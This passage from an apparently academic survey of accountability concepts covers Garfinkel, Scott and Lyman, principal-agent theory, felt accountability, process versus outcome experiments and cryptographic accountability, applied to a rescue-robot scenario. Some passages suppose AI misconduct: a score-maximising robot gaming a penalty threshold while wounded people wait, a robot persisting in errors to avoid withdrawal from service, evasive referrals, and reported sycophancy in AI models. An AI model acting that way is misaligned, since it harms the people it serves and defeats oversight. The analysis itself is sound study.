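Garfinkel was mostly interested in conduct that passes without comment. Scott and Lyman (1968), in *Accounts*, studied what people say when conduct has gone wrong. They define an account as a statement that explains untoward behaviour and bridges the gap between what someone did and what others expected. This definition is narrower than the usual sense of "account" because it leaves out routine reports. An account usually follows what Scott and Lyman call a valuative inquiry, a request to explain something inappropriate or unexpected. Cody and Dunn, in a later text also called *Accounts*, point out that people also volunteer accounts when they realise one is due. S1 could have done this by reporting its delay from the roadside.

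Scott and Lyman divide accounts into excuses and justifications. Someone who makes an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility for it, while someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong. For example, a soldier who admits to killing but says that the dead were enemies who deserved it is offering a justification. Each kind has subtypes, illustrated here with the invented case of a van driver who arrives late.

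| Kind | Subtype | What the driver might say |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | Accident | "A tyre burst on the motorway." |
| Excuse | Defeasibility (lack of knowledge or free choice) | "Nobody told me the road was closed." |
| Excuse | Biological drives | "I was starving, so I had to stop and eat." |
| Excuse | Scapegoating | "The warehouse made me late again." |
| Justification | Denial of injury | "You don't need it until tomorrow anyway." |
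| Justification | Denial of the victim | "You never pay on time, so you can wait." |
| Justification | Condemnation of the condemners | "Your own drivers are later than I am." |
| Justification | Appeal to loyalties | "I stopped to help a friend who had broken down." |
| Justification | Sad tale (a dismal past that explains the present) | "After the year I've had, what do you expect?" |
| Justification | Self-fulfilment | "I took the coast road because I needed it." |

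The first four justifications come from Gresham Sykes and David Matza's 1957 work on how young offenders explain themselves. The boundary between excuses and justifications is less firm than it appears in the table, because the same words can serve as either. A person who says "I was following orders" may mean that they had no choice, which is an excuse, or that obeying was right, which is a justification.

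People honour an account when it fits the background expectations they share with whoever gives it. They may refuse it if the harm is too grave. In Scott and Lyman's example, a person who accidentally lets a pet turtle drown may be forgiven, but the same carelessness with a baby is much harder to excuse. People also refuse an account that conflicts with supposed common knowledge. Accidents are acceptable excuses because they rarely happen to any one person, so nobody will believe a driver who blames a burst tyre every Monday. The style of an account also matters, since a friend who expects a casual apology may take offence at a formal written statement.

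This makes honouring a poor test of truth, since a group may accept a familiar lie or reject an unfamiliar fact. Researchers who want to know whether an AI model's explanation is true have to test it in other ways. Honouring also varies with the audience. An engineer and a doctor waiting in zone X might disagree about whether "the map was only two hours old" was a reasonable thing for S1 to say.

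Scott and Lyman also describe ways of avoiding an account. A person can say that the reasons are secret or too complicated to explain, refer the questioner to somebody else, or claim to be acting in a different role from the one the questioner assumes. A robot could easily do any of these. S1 could meet a requirement to "reply to every question" by answering "ask the mapping drones", so the specification has to define when a referral is good enough.

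*Accounts* may overstate the offender's part in producing an account. *Cooperative Accounts*, a later study, criticises researchers who picture an offender offering an account and a reproacher evaluating it. The two often negotiate, and the injured party may even suggest the excuse ("you must have been stuck in traffic") to avoid a quarrel. This is kind between friends but risky in an investigation, because a program built to be agreeable might accept whatever explanation its operator proposed.

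C. Wright Mills anticipated some of this in a 1940 article on "vocabularies of motive". He treated motives as the words in which people explain conduct to themselves and others, and considered a motive adequate if it satisfies whoever is asking. Each setting has its own stock of acceptable words. A company director can tell shareholders that a decision was made for profit, but a priest would be unwise to give a congregation the same reason. Mills added that people ask themselves before they act how they could explain the action, and sometimes drop a plan because they can't think of an acceptable answer. Bovens made a similar point about officials who adjust policies because they expect awkward questions, but Mills's point applies to any audience, including an imagined one.

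In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens says that being accountable for one's activities means giving the reasons for them and supplying the normative grounds that may justify them. S1's last answer did both, giving the age of the map as its reason for not requesting a mapping mission and the norm as its ground. Giddens also holds that people know how to do many things that they can't put into words, so a person who can't state a reason may still have had one. Accounting researchers later drew on his work to study how colleagues answer to one another informally.

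### Machines that show what they are doing

In the 1990s, researchers on human-computer interaction began to ask whether a machine could be accountable in something like Garfinkel's sense. The computer scientist Paul Dourish observed in *Accounting for System Action* (1996) that ethnomethodologists' role in software design was generally limited to the early stages, when designers study a workplace and gather requirements. He wanted to change how the systems themselves were built.

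*Accounting for System Behaviour* (Dourish, 1995), a conference paper that became a book chapter in 1997, gives the example of a digital photocopier. A user asks for six double-sided copies of a 20-page document, and the paper runs out halfway through. The machine may have made three complete copies or six half-copies, depending on how it works, and a general-purpose control panel has no information about which. Similarly, a computer copying a file to a remote disk may show that the job is 40% complete and then report that the disk is unavailable. Most likely none of the file arrived, because the computer had read 40% of it from the local disk before trying to contact the remote one.

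His remedy is to give each component an "account", a model of its own behaviour that the interface can consult. The account is causally connected to the component, so a change in the machine's behaviour changes the account, and a user can alter the behaviour by editing the account. An account therefore differs from a log, which a system writes but doesn't use. Dourish says that an account must be accurate but can be imprecise. For example, it can describe a copier that handles several pages at once as handling one at a time, as long as the copier can get into a state that fits this description whenever the user might step in. He calls accountability "essentially a form of constructed consistency".

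Designers can test for this by stopping the copier at every point where a user could, and checking whether its account explains the pages in the tray. S1 would pass a similar test if its display always showed where it was, which route it was following and what was holding it up. The operator might then have noticed the obstacle within minutes, while there was still time to send the large drone. A definition that only requires answers after a failure could not have given the operator that chance to help the wounded people in zone X.

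Dourish's account explains how a machine reached its present state but not why that state was a good one, so it supplies at most half of what Giddens asks for. The designer also decides in advance which aspects of the machine's behaviour to reveal, whereas the people in Garfinkel's studies adjust to one another as they go. Dourish tries to reduce this difference by borrowing recipient design from conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk. Speakers shape what they say for a particular listener, and a system's account should likewise vary in detail with who is consulting it and why.

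Bellotti and Edwards, in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), cite Dourish but divide the ideas differently. They write about context-aware systems, which sense their surroundings and the people in them and act on what they infer. Intelligibility means that such a system can show its users what it knows, how it knows it, and what it is doing about it. Their example is a thermostat that displays its target temperature. If the room is hot and the setting looks reasonable, the occupant can work out that the air conditioning has failed. The equipment would be much harder to live with if the thermostat were hidden.

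Bellotti and Edwards define accountability mainly as something that applies to users. A system that mediates between people has to make them visible to each other so that they can answer for what they do. An experimental system at Apple played sounds when other people opened folders that a user had shared, and some users were disturbed to learn how often strangers looked through their files. Bellotti and Edwards conclude that designers should enforce the disclosure of identities and actions, tell users what the system can do, give them feedback, and leave them in control. They also write at one point that the systems themselves must be accountable, so they don't use the term strictly. But under their main definition, S1's answers to the operator count as intelligibility. Accountability would mean, for instance, that the medical staff in zone X could see who had sent their supplies by the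 longer route.

They argue for user control partly because they doubt that a machine can infer what people want. Software has become much better at this since 2001, which weakens that part of the argument, but the case for intelligibility does not depend on their doubt. If a system acts on its own inferences more often, its users have more decisions to check and fewer chances to notice them being made.

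### A description of social order, or a duty?

A policy scholar could reply that none of this is accountability, and that ethnomethodologists have explained how social order is possible but given the explanation a misleading name. A pickpocket's actions may be intelligible to a watching detective, and so may those of a minister who ignores parliament. Garfinkel describes how people recognise what others are doing, but he doesn't say who owes whom an explanation, about what, or what happens if they don't give one.

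Sociologists can answer that the order they describe is already a moral one. The students' friends were angry as well as puzzled, because they thought they were entitled to be understood and that the students had no right to pretend not to understand. Garfinkel says that people use these shared expectations to entitle one another to converse without interference, and that they immediately try to repair any departure. Parliaments and courts depend on shared expectations too, since a minister can't justify anything to a committee unless both sides already know what counts as an answer.

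The reply refutes the claim that duties have no place in Garfinkel's picture, but it doesn't answer the rest of the objection. It shows that people do hold each other to certain expectations, but not whether they ought to. Ethnomethodologists deliberately decline to judge that, a policy that Garfinkel and his colleague Harvey Sacks called "ethnomethodological indifference". A duty to make sense is also much weaker than a duty to answer for harm, since the pickpocket can act intelligibly without answering for the theft. Anyone who writes a specification from this literature alone can require S1 to be understandable, but will have to look elsewhere to establish who may question it and about which decisions.

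### What the two surveys take from sociology

Both surveys that ask what an accountable software agent would need list sociology among the fields they cover, but they draw very little on the work described here. Cranefield and Oren's 90-entry bibliography includes nothing by Garfinkel, Scott and Lyman, Mills, Giddens, Dourish, or Bellotti and Edwards, and the 2018 paper doesn't cite them either. Cranefield and Oren quote Schedler on explanations that "excuse or justify questionable behavior", which is the closest either survey comes to this work, but they do not distinguish excuses from justifications.

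The omission matters because these sociologists studied problems that the surveys leave open. Cranefield and colleagues' formal sketch of answerability assumes that the account-giver and account-taker share an understanding of what counts as a valid reply. Garfinkel's students found how much such an understanding contains and how hard it is to write down. The 2018 paper also proposes that a software agent could save storage by keeping only what it needs to answer questions within an agreed scope. The clinic's files show a risk in that plan, since the researchers came with questions that nobody had agreed on in advance. Sociology offers no algorithm for either problem, but Dourish's idea of fitting an account to its recipient is a start on choosing what to tell the operator.

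### Sorting S1's answers

S1's path plan is neither an excuse nor a justification, because it shows where S1 went without explaining why the delivery was late.

On its own, S1's reply that C3 was in the way sounds like an excuse that blames another robot. C3 then confirmed that it was on a rescue, which made the reply a justification, because S1 was right to give way. The closest subtype of justification is an appeal to loyalties, although S1 was serving the operator's priorities and not a friend. The two robots produced this account together, and it covers only the first hour.

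S1 explained the later hours by citing an unmapped obstacle, an excuse that combines an accident with a lack of knowledge. This would be a good excuse in an ordinary week, but blocked roads are common after an earthquake, and an account-taker who knows this can fairly ask why S1 did not expect one. The operator roughly did this by asking next about the mapping mission.

S1's answer to that question, that its norm did not allow a request, is the hardest to classify because the same words could be a justification or an excuse. If the answer is a justification, S1 is claiming that it was right not to ask for a mission and would do the same again. If it is an excuse, S1 is claiming that someone should have mapped the route but that it was not free to request this, which points the operator towards whoever set the threshold. The operator accepted the answer and changed the norm, which fits an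 excuse slightly better. To settle which it meant, S1 would have to report whether it considered the norm suitable for an earthquake, and nothing in the scenario suggests that it had a view.

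## Management: assigned duties and the expectation of being judged

S1's last answer would be easier to classify if someone had settled before the mission whether S1 or the operator should decide when a map was too old. Management researchers pay more attention than sociologists to this earlier stage, when people are assigned work and start to think about being judged. Economists treat accountability as a way to control people whose effort is hard to see. Psychologists study how expecting to be judged changes people's thinking, and some accounting researchers ask how much explanation anyone can fairly demand.

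### Paying for effort that nobody can see

In principal-agent theory, a principal hires an agent who knows more about the work and may prefer to do less of it. The main difficulty is hidden action. The principal sees the result but not the effort behind it, and the result also depends on luck.

Suppose a delivery firm earns €200 when a parcel arrives on time and nothing when it is late. A driver who checks the roads before leaving is on time nine days out of ten, and one who doesn't is on time only five. The driver finds checking tedious and wants €20 a day for doing it, and could earn €100 a day elsewhere. The firm can't see whether the driver checks.

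At a flat wage of €100 the driver has no reason to check, and the firm on average pays out everything it earns. A bonus *b* for punctuality is worth 0.9*b* a day to a driver who checks and 0.5*b* to one who doesn't, so checking pays if

0.9*b* − 20 ≥ 0.5*b*, which means *b* ≥ 50.

With a bonus of €50, the firm can cut the fixed wage to €75, because 75 + 0.9 × 50 − 20 = 100, as much as the driver could earn elsewhere. The firm now earns €180 a day on average, pays €120 and keeps €60.

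Even a driver who checks every morning loses the bonus one day in ten through bad luck. If the driver dislikes uncertain income and wants an extra €10 a day to accept it, the firm would do better to spend €4 a day on a device that shows whether the driver checked, and pay a flat €120 for checking. The device wouldn't be worth buying if the driver didn't mind the risk.

Neither the bonus nor the device requires the driver to explain anything, which is why Bovens objected to equating control with accountability. In Koppell's terms, the firm has made the driver controllable. Explanations can still be useful as evidence. Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) that a principal can improve a contract by using any additional signal that carries information about what the agent did. A driver's claim that the road was blocked carries little information, since a careless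 driver would say the same. A traffic report confirming the blockage carries much more, as did C3's confirmation that it had been in S1's way.

Cranefield and Oren use similar reasoning to argue that accountability motivates software. A rational software agent that responds to sanctions would put extra resources into goals it is accountable for, and would point out mitigating circumstances when it fails for reasons outside its control.

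### One accountable person for each task

Principal-agent theory usually takes it for granted that the principal knows whose work to reward. On a large project this may be unclear, and many managers settle it with a RACI chart, which records who is Responsible, Accountable, Consulted and Informed for each activity. As Cranefield and Oren explain, the responsible parties do the work, and there can be several of them, but exactly one person is accountable. That person has "yes or no authority" over the activity and can't pass the blame upwards. The relief operation has no such chart in the scenario, but one might look like this:

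| Activity | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver supplies to zone X | S1 | Operator | C3, mapping drones | Medical staff in zone X |
| Set the age limit for maps | Fleet engineers | Operator | Mapping drones | All robots |
| Postpone drone maintenance | Mapping drones | Operator | Maintenance technician | Supervisor |

"Responsible" here means forward-looking responsibility, since managers draw up the chart before anything has gone wrong. "Accountable" means both being in charge and having to answer for the result. S1 drove the route, but the operator could have overruled it. On this chart, then, S1's answers to questions are a worker's report to a manager, and the account that matters is the one the operator must give the supervisor.

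Managers insist on naming one accountable person so that nobody can assume somebody else was checking. This avoids the problem of many hands, but not in the way Bovens considered fairest, because under a RACI chart the operator could have to answer for a map limit that an engineer chose badly.

The chart also shows what went wrong with the drones' maintenance. A technician belonged in the "Consulted" column, but the operator didn't consult one. After the drones failed, a new norm made this consultation compulsory, which amounts to adding the technician to that column. A tester can check in minutes that every activity has exactly one accountable person. But the chart leaves out who may question that person, by what standard, and what happens if the answers are poor.

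### Expecting to be judged

Assigning someone a duty on a chart has little effect if they have never thought about the chart. Many organisational researchers therefore study felt accountability, a person's expectation that they may have to justify their conduct to someone who can reward or punish them. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, break this expectation into parts: the person thinks they could be evaluated, even if they never are; believes they may have to explain themselves; has an audience that matters to them; and expects rewards or sanctions to depend on that audience's judgement. The audience is usually someone else, but Hall and colleagues allow that people can also judge themselves.

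The psychologist Philip Tetlock described accountability in this sense as a state of mind rather than a state of affairs, and the two can differ. An official who doesn't know that auditors will arrive next week is accountable by Bovens's definition but doesn't feel accountable. An employee who wrongly believes that the boss reads every email feels accountable even for messages the boss never sees.

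This is also why felt accountability affects a decision before anyone has asked for an account. Besides dropping plans that would be hard to defend, as Mills described, a person who expects questions can look for more information or keep notes. The expectation changes the decision even if the questions never come. Unexpected questions come too late to improve a decision already made, though they may affect the next one.

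Dwight Frink and Richard Klimoski argued in 1998 that researchers had focused too much on single episodes. They drew on role theory, which explains how people learn what a job requires from the expectations of supervisors and colleagues. Those expectations build up over time and may conflict. Later writers added that trust can take the place of accountability, since a manager who trusts an employee has less reason to check on them. People therefore have a motive to cultivate trust to escape scrutiny, and Hall and colleagues cite a theory that some leaders do this.

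Studies in their review associate felt accountability with greater job satisfaction but also with more tension at work. Others link being accountable to stronger age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance appraisals.

### When the expectation improves judgement

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tried to explain these mixed results. They assumed that people avoid mental work when they can. Someone who knows what the audience thinks, and hasn't yet taken a position, can simply agree with it. Someone who doesn't know has to anticipate objections from several sides, a strategy called preemptive self-criticism. People who have already taken a position put most of their effort into showing that they were right, which is called defensive bolstering.

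The experimenters randomly assigned 325 people to different conditions and asked them about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded discussion with another participant, whose views were unknown to them, consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Some groups wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others wrote them down afterwards. The experimenters then scored the complexity of these thoughts. A person who only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, while someone torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing the innocent scored 3.

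The results supported all three predictions. People moved towards the audience's views when they knew them, thought in more complex ways when they did not know them and had not yet taken a stand, and justified themselves once they had taken one.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and set out when accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically. People must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. The audience should also want accuracy, care how people reach their judgements, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People tend to conform when they know what the audience wants to hear, and to get defensive when they learn of the audience only after deciding.

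However, thinking harder doesn't always lead to a better answer. People who have never learned the relevant statistics won't work them out just because they expect to be questioned. Accountable people may even give more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because ignoring a detail is hard to defend.

A researcher quoted by Government Executive (2017) concluded that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement and choice. In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, however, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016, and found many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, along with some negative ones. The two conclusions may be compatible, because experimenters often create the conditions in which accountability helps. They tell participants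 that someone will examine their reasoning but don't reveal that person's views, whereas most employees have a fair idea of what their boss thinks.

The 266 experiments have other limitations. About 83% took place in a laboratory and 73% used students. The most common effect of accountability was that people took longer to decide, which may help them decide well but is not itself an improvement. A later experiment with professional regulators as well as students, *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, is somewhat reassuring. Regulators who expected to explain themselves took more time, recalled facts more accurately and were not unduly swayed by the latest information. But Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, had earlier studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting, and found that accountability sometimes led them to stress information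 that was acceptable to the people they answered to over information that was more accurate.

### Judging methods or judging results

An account-taker also has to decide what to judge. Under pure process accountability, people answer for how they made a decision, whatever the result, while under pure outcome accountability they answer only for the result. According to *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2017), American policymakers after 2002 relied mainly on outcome accountability, in the form of high-stakes tests, to improve public schools.

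*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) sets out the arguments for both process and outcome accountability. Defenders of process accountability consider it unfair to punish people for results they can't control, since this only rewards the lucky. Their opponents reply that judging the process encourages empty rituals and lets everyone excuse a failure by saying they followed best practice. S1 defended itself this way when it pointed to its norm while the wounded were still waiting.

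Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. It made people less likely to keep investing in failing projects, helped them judge more accurately how likely they were to be right, and led them to search more thoroughly for information. But Patil and colleagues point out that these comparisons were not quite fair. Experimenters usually left the process groups to guess what a good process was, which encourages careful thought, whereas many workplaces have rules that people can cite to defend themselves. Experimenters also tended to promise the process groups an interview, which may have made participants feel that their opinions were valued. Small changes of wording can also matter, because "we ask that you explain" sounds friendlier than "you will be required to explain".

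*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test. For almost ten months in 2014 and 2015, 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. There were 137 questions, and forecasters could revise their answers until each question closed. All the forecasters received the same 90-minute training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to outcome, process or hybrid accountability.

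Outcome forecasters answered only for accuracy. Process forecasters received a score out of 100 for their methods. Half the score was for habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half was for how useful other trained forecasters found their reasoning. The hybrid group answered equally for accuracy and methods. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst. For example, someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

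| Type of accountability | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, and its lead over process accountability grew with time. Process forecasters were better at sharing what they knew, since people who read their explanations improved their own forecasts more. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one version of each system, and a better process score might have changed the result.

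In a separate comparison, forecasters with no accountability scored 0.411, against 0.282 for those accountable for outcomes. This difference is larger but less reliable, because the two groups were not well matched and the unaccountable forecasters received no feedback. The lack of feedback alone could explain part of the gap.

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants, including Chang's tournament. They found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better on simple ones, by nearly one standard deviation. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because only three of the nine tasks counted as simple.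 The list of studies also appears to contain errors, since it gives one small experiment the same group sizes as Chang's tournament and shows another with nobody in its process group.

An operator with one late delivery to go on has to look at S1's process to tell bad planning from bad luck. The forecasting results might suggest judging S1 by its deliveries, since driving through an earthquake zone is complex, but luck tends to average out over 137 forecasts and can't over a single trip.

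### How much explanation is fair

Most of these experimenters treat the account as a means of improving decisions, but a group of accounting researchers has asked what it is like to have to give one. John Roberts and Robert Scapens, in *Accounting Systems and Systems of Accountability* (1985), drew on Giddens and defined accountability very broadly as the giving and demanding of reasons for conduct. They separated a company's accounting system, with its rules and categories, from the way people use it to hold each other to account. Colleagues who meet every day can ask each other to explain a figure, but managers at a distant head office may have little else to go on, so they are more likely to mistake it for a complete description of what happened.

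*The Possibilities of Accountability* (Roberts, 1991) distinguishes two forms of accountability. Roberts calls the hierarchical form "individualising" because it compares people with targets and with each other, and leaves them preoccupied with how they look to their superiors. A sales manager who dreads the monthly figures may come to see colleagues as rivals or obstacles. The "socialising" form occurs when people of roughly equal power talk face to face. The same manager, explaining a late order to a colleague over lunch, is reminded that they depend on each other's work. Roberts valued socialising accountability but recognised that it grows out of local contact and is hard to extend across a large organisation.

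S1 and C3 had a somewhat similar exchange when they met on the narrow route and S1 agreed to give way. That exchange helped the casualties more than a later inquiry could have. But Roberts was mainly concerned with how people come to see themselves, and nothing in the scenario suggests that S1 has any view of itself.

In *The Limits of Accountability* (2009), Martin Messner asks whether more accountability is always better. He builds on the philosopher Judith Butler's *Giving an Account of Oneself* (2005). Butler argues that people can't fully explain who they are or why they act, because they were shaped by relationships that began before they could remember or describe them. They also have to explain themselves using language and norms they didn't choose. Insisting on a complete and coherent account can therefore be a kind of ethical violence.

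Messner identifies three limits on people's ability to account for their conduct. They do not fully understand their own conduct, so an experienced manager may make a good decision without being able to say how. They face demands they did not invite, sometimes from several people at once. They also have to explain themselves in somebody else's terms, so a doctor who must justify a treatment by its cost may be unable to express the actual reason for it.

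Messner's argument concerns the demand for a *complete* account, so it doesn't let a dishonest director who signed a false report avoid all questions by pleading that nobody fully understands their own motives. The director can still say whether they read the report, who prepared it and what they knew at the time, and it isn't unfair to insist on those answers.

### Where the caution comes from

Cranefield and Oren mention another drawback of accountability. Citing the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, they note that people who may have to answer for their decisions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. They attribute this to human psychology. Designers might accidentally build the same biases into software, but Cranefield and Oren expect a rational system that can reason about accountability to avoid such problems.

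There is some evidence that people's caution is calculated. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Livnat-Lerer and Kogut ran two studies of the same financial dilemma, one with real gains and losses and one with an imagined scenario. People who expected to be judged by someone who would know the outcome chose a less risky option, apparently because they foresaw how a bad result would look. A program that could predict its operator's reaction might choose the same way.

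Suppose S1 can choose between a long route that always takes five hours and a short one that takes one hour nine times out of ten and eight hours the tenth time, for an average of 1.7 hours. The operator deducts ten points for any delivery that takes more than six hours and otherwise leaves S1 alone. S1 then loses no points on the long route and an average of one point on the short one. If S1 only maximizes its score, it will take the long route, and the wounded will wait an average of 3.3 hours longer. This choice is rational and doesn't involve anxiety or bias. If the operator deducted one point for every hour instead, S1 would take the short route.

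Cranefield and Oren recommend something like the six-hour rule for deciding when to open an inquiry. They argue that an account-taker should act when performance falls below an acceptable minimum, not whenever it falls short of the best possible. A passenger who was told to expect a trip of 20 to 30 minutes has no grounds to complain if it takes 25. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless inquiries, but it encourages excessive caution if penalties depend on the same threshold.

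Other side effects can arise without human psychology. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an agent with several tasks will neglect those that the principal doesn't measure. If the operator scores S1 only on punctuality, S1 has a reason not to give way to C3. Conformity can also be rational. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast describes a manager who checks a subordinate's report against the manager's own opinion. The subordinate then does best by guessing that opinion, even if doing so makes the report less accurate.

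AI models have shown this kind of conformity. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants of the time tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. One likely cause was training on human ratings, since raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Cranefield and Oren could reply that the models also inherited a human bias from the human writing they learned from. That may be part of the explanation, but rewarding a system for approval encourages it to seek approval wherever its other habits come from.

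Defensiveness is a harder case. People defend past decisions partly to protect their self-image, a motive that a program without a self-image would lack. But Jacob Gersen and Matthew Stephenson's *Over-Accountability* (2014) describes officials who persist with a policy they no longer believe in because changing course would make them look incompetent. If the operator withdrew robots from service whenever they admitted a mistake, a rational S1 with the goal of staying in service would have the same reason to persist.

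Cranefield and Oren are therefore probably right that software can escape job tension and wounded pride, but wrong to expect reasoning ability alone to remove caution or conformity. Those depend on what the account-taker rewards, which is at least easier to change than human nature. Their argument also has a drawback, because if accountability improves people's judgement mainly by making them less lazy, software that already examines every option has less to gain from it.

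### What the operator can ask of S1, and the supervisor of the operator

S1 is an unusual agent in principal-agent theory. A driver can conceal whether they checked the roads, but S1's stored record could show whether it compared routes and how old its maps were. S1 also has no reason to avoid work unless its designers make it save power or computing time. The operator's effort is much harder to observe. The supervisor can see that the drones have failed, but has to ask to find out that the operator never spoke to a technician.

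To give S1 something like felt accountability, its designers would have to make it consider future questions while it plans. Cranefield and Oren suggest that such a program might choose plans that include record-keeping or that count as best practice. An engineer could test for this by running the same mission with and without a warning that somebody will review it. We would hope that the warning makes a person more careful, but the designer of a rescue robot might well prefer that it make no difference, because S1 should plan just as carefully when nobody will review the mission.

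The operator presumably felt accountable, but this may not have helped. After a delay that better maps might have prevented, the operator could easily defend more mapping but would have had to explain keeping the maintenance checks. If the supervisor had asked beforehand what problems the extra flights might cause, without revealing a preference, the operator would have had more reason to think about the drones. Asking only after the drones had failed would be more likely to make the operator defend the decision.

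S1 does well if the operator judges its process and badly if the operator judges its result. The operator handled the maintenance badly by both standards, skipping an obvious consultation and losing several drones. It would still be unfair to demand that the operator account for everything they considered during an emergency. The supervisor can fairly ask whether the operator consulted anyone, and asking this was enough to produce the new norm. It is less clear that asking too much of S1 could wrong it.

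## Computer security and distributed systems: proving who broke the rules

The supervisor knew whom to question about the drones, because only the operator could have postponed their maintenance. When a network of computers fails, finding the machine or person at fault is often much harder. Computer scientists who write about accountability have mostly worked on this problem. Their definitions are more exact than any in policy studies or management, partly because they leave out the requirement to explain one's actions.

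### Four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, an early writer on computing and accountability, did care about explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that she treated accountability or answerability as a crucial aspect of responsibility. In a 1996 essay, she warned that societies were losing accountability as they came to rely on computers, and identified four barriers to it.

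The first is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also found in large organisations. Nissenbaum's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between 1985 and 1987. Its software contained errors, and its engineers had left out the hardware safety locks used in earlier models. Its error messages gave hospital staff very little information, and its manufacturer was slow to believe the first reports. Many people had contributed to the harm, and the staff closest to it had made none of the design decisions that led to it.

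The second barrier is bugs. People expect all software to contain errors, so they tend to treat a harmful one as bad luck. The third is blaming the computer, as when a bank clerk says the system made a mistake and nobody asks who set it up. The fourth is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their programs but sell them under licences that disclaim responsibility for the damage the programs do.

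All four could obscure what happened in zone X. The delay involved the mapping drones' designers, the engineers who wrote S1's route planner and whoever wrote the norm. The drones' manufacturer could call the missing obstacle an ordinary mapping error and point to its licence, and the operator could say that S1 had chosen the route.

Later computer scientists took on a smaller task: detecting violations of a rule and attributing each one to somebody. *Towards a Theory of Accountability and Audit*, by Jagadeesan, Jeffrey and colleagues, describes accountability mechanisms as relying on "after-the-fact verification", an alternative to the usual approach in computer security of preventing violations. *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, by Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, gives the example of a doctor who needs the records of another practice's patient in an emergency. If the system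 kept out every unauthorised doctor, the patient could die. It is better to let the doctor in, record the access and the stated reason for it, and check later that the emergency was genuine.

### Following how information is used

*Information Accountability* (Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues, 2008) applies this approach to personal data. In its example, Alice has a three-year-old with a severe chronic illness. She buys books about it, searches the web and joins online support groups. Later an employer turns her down for a job, and she suspects that a background check marked her as likely to have high health costs. The employer's use of the information harmed her. Alice may be happy for other parents to know about her interest in the illness, which the usual remedy of keeping her reading secret would prevent.

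Their model is the 1970 American law on credit reports. It lets credit bureaus collect a great deal of data but restricts what anyone may do with the results. People can see and correct their own data, and a lender who refuses a loan has to justify the decision by citing the specific data behind it.

Weitzner and colleagues propose three components for doing the same online. Computers would log each use of information that might be relevant to a rule, a shared language would express the rules, and reasoning tools would check the logs against the rules. In Alice's case, the employer's log would show that its hiring software had used her book purchases, and the reasoning tool would report that the rules forbid this.

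The credit law requires reasons, so this proposal is closer to answerability than most of the work that followed. But it has two weaknesses. Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that nobody wants every mouse click recorded, yet it is unclear how to prove compliance without such a record. The scheme also relies on the employer to keep an honest log of its own misconduct.

### A judge who never blames the innocent

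Cryptographers start from the assumption that some parties will lie. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, wanted a general definition for tasks such as voting, auctions and contract-signing, in which people depend on authorities that they only partly trust. Each task has a protocol, a set of rules for what every party must do and send. A judge, which can be a person or a program, examines the evidence and may state a verdict about who broke the protocol. The protocol provides accountability for a given goal if the judge meets two conditions:

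1. Fairness: the judge never blames a party that followed the protocol.
2. Completeness: whenever the goal fails because of misbehaviour, the judge blames someone who misbehaved.

A version for real cryptography tolerates a tiny probability of error, since a cheat might guess somebody's secret key.

Verdicts are logical formulas in which dis(A) means that party A was dishonest, that is, broke the protocol. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) gives the example dis(A) ∧ (dis(B) ∨ dis(C)), which blames A and at least one of B and C.

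Suppose that a warehouse W has to send ten boxes of medicine to a field hospital H by drone D, and the goal is for all ten to arrive. An honest warehouse keeps the drone until it has signed for ten boxes. An honest drone counts the boxes before it signs, offers them all to the hospital, and brings back any that the hospital won't sign for. An honest hospital signs for every box that the drone hands over, and for no others. If the hospital then reports that it has only six boxes, the judge can reason as follows:

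| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| W has no signature from D for ten boxes | dis(W) |
| D signed for ten, has H's signature for six and brought none back | dis(D) |
| D signed for ten, has H's signature for six and brought four back | dis(D) ∨ dis(H) |
| D signed for ten and has H's signature for ten | dis(H) |

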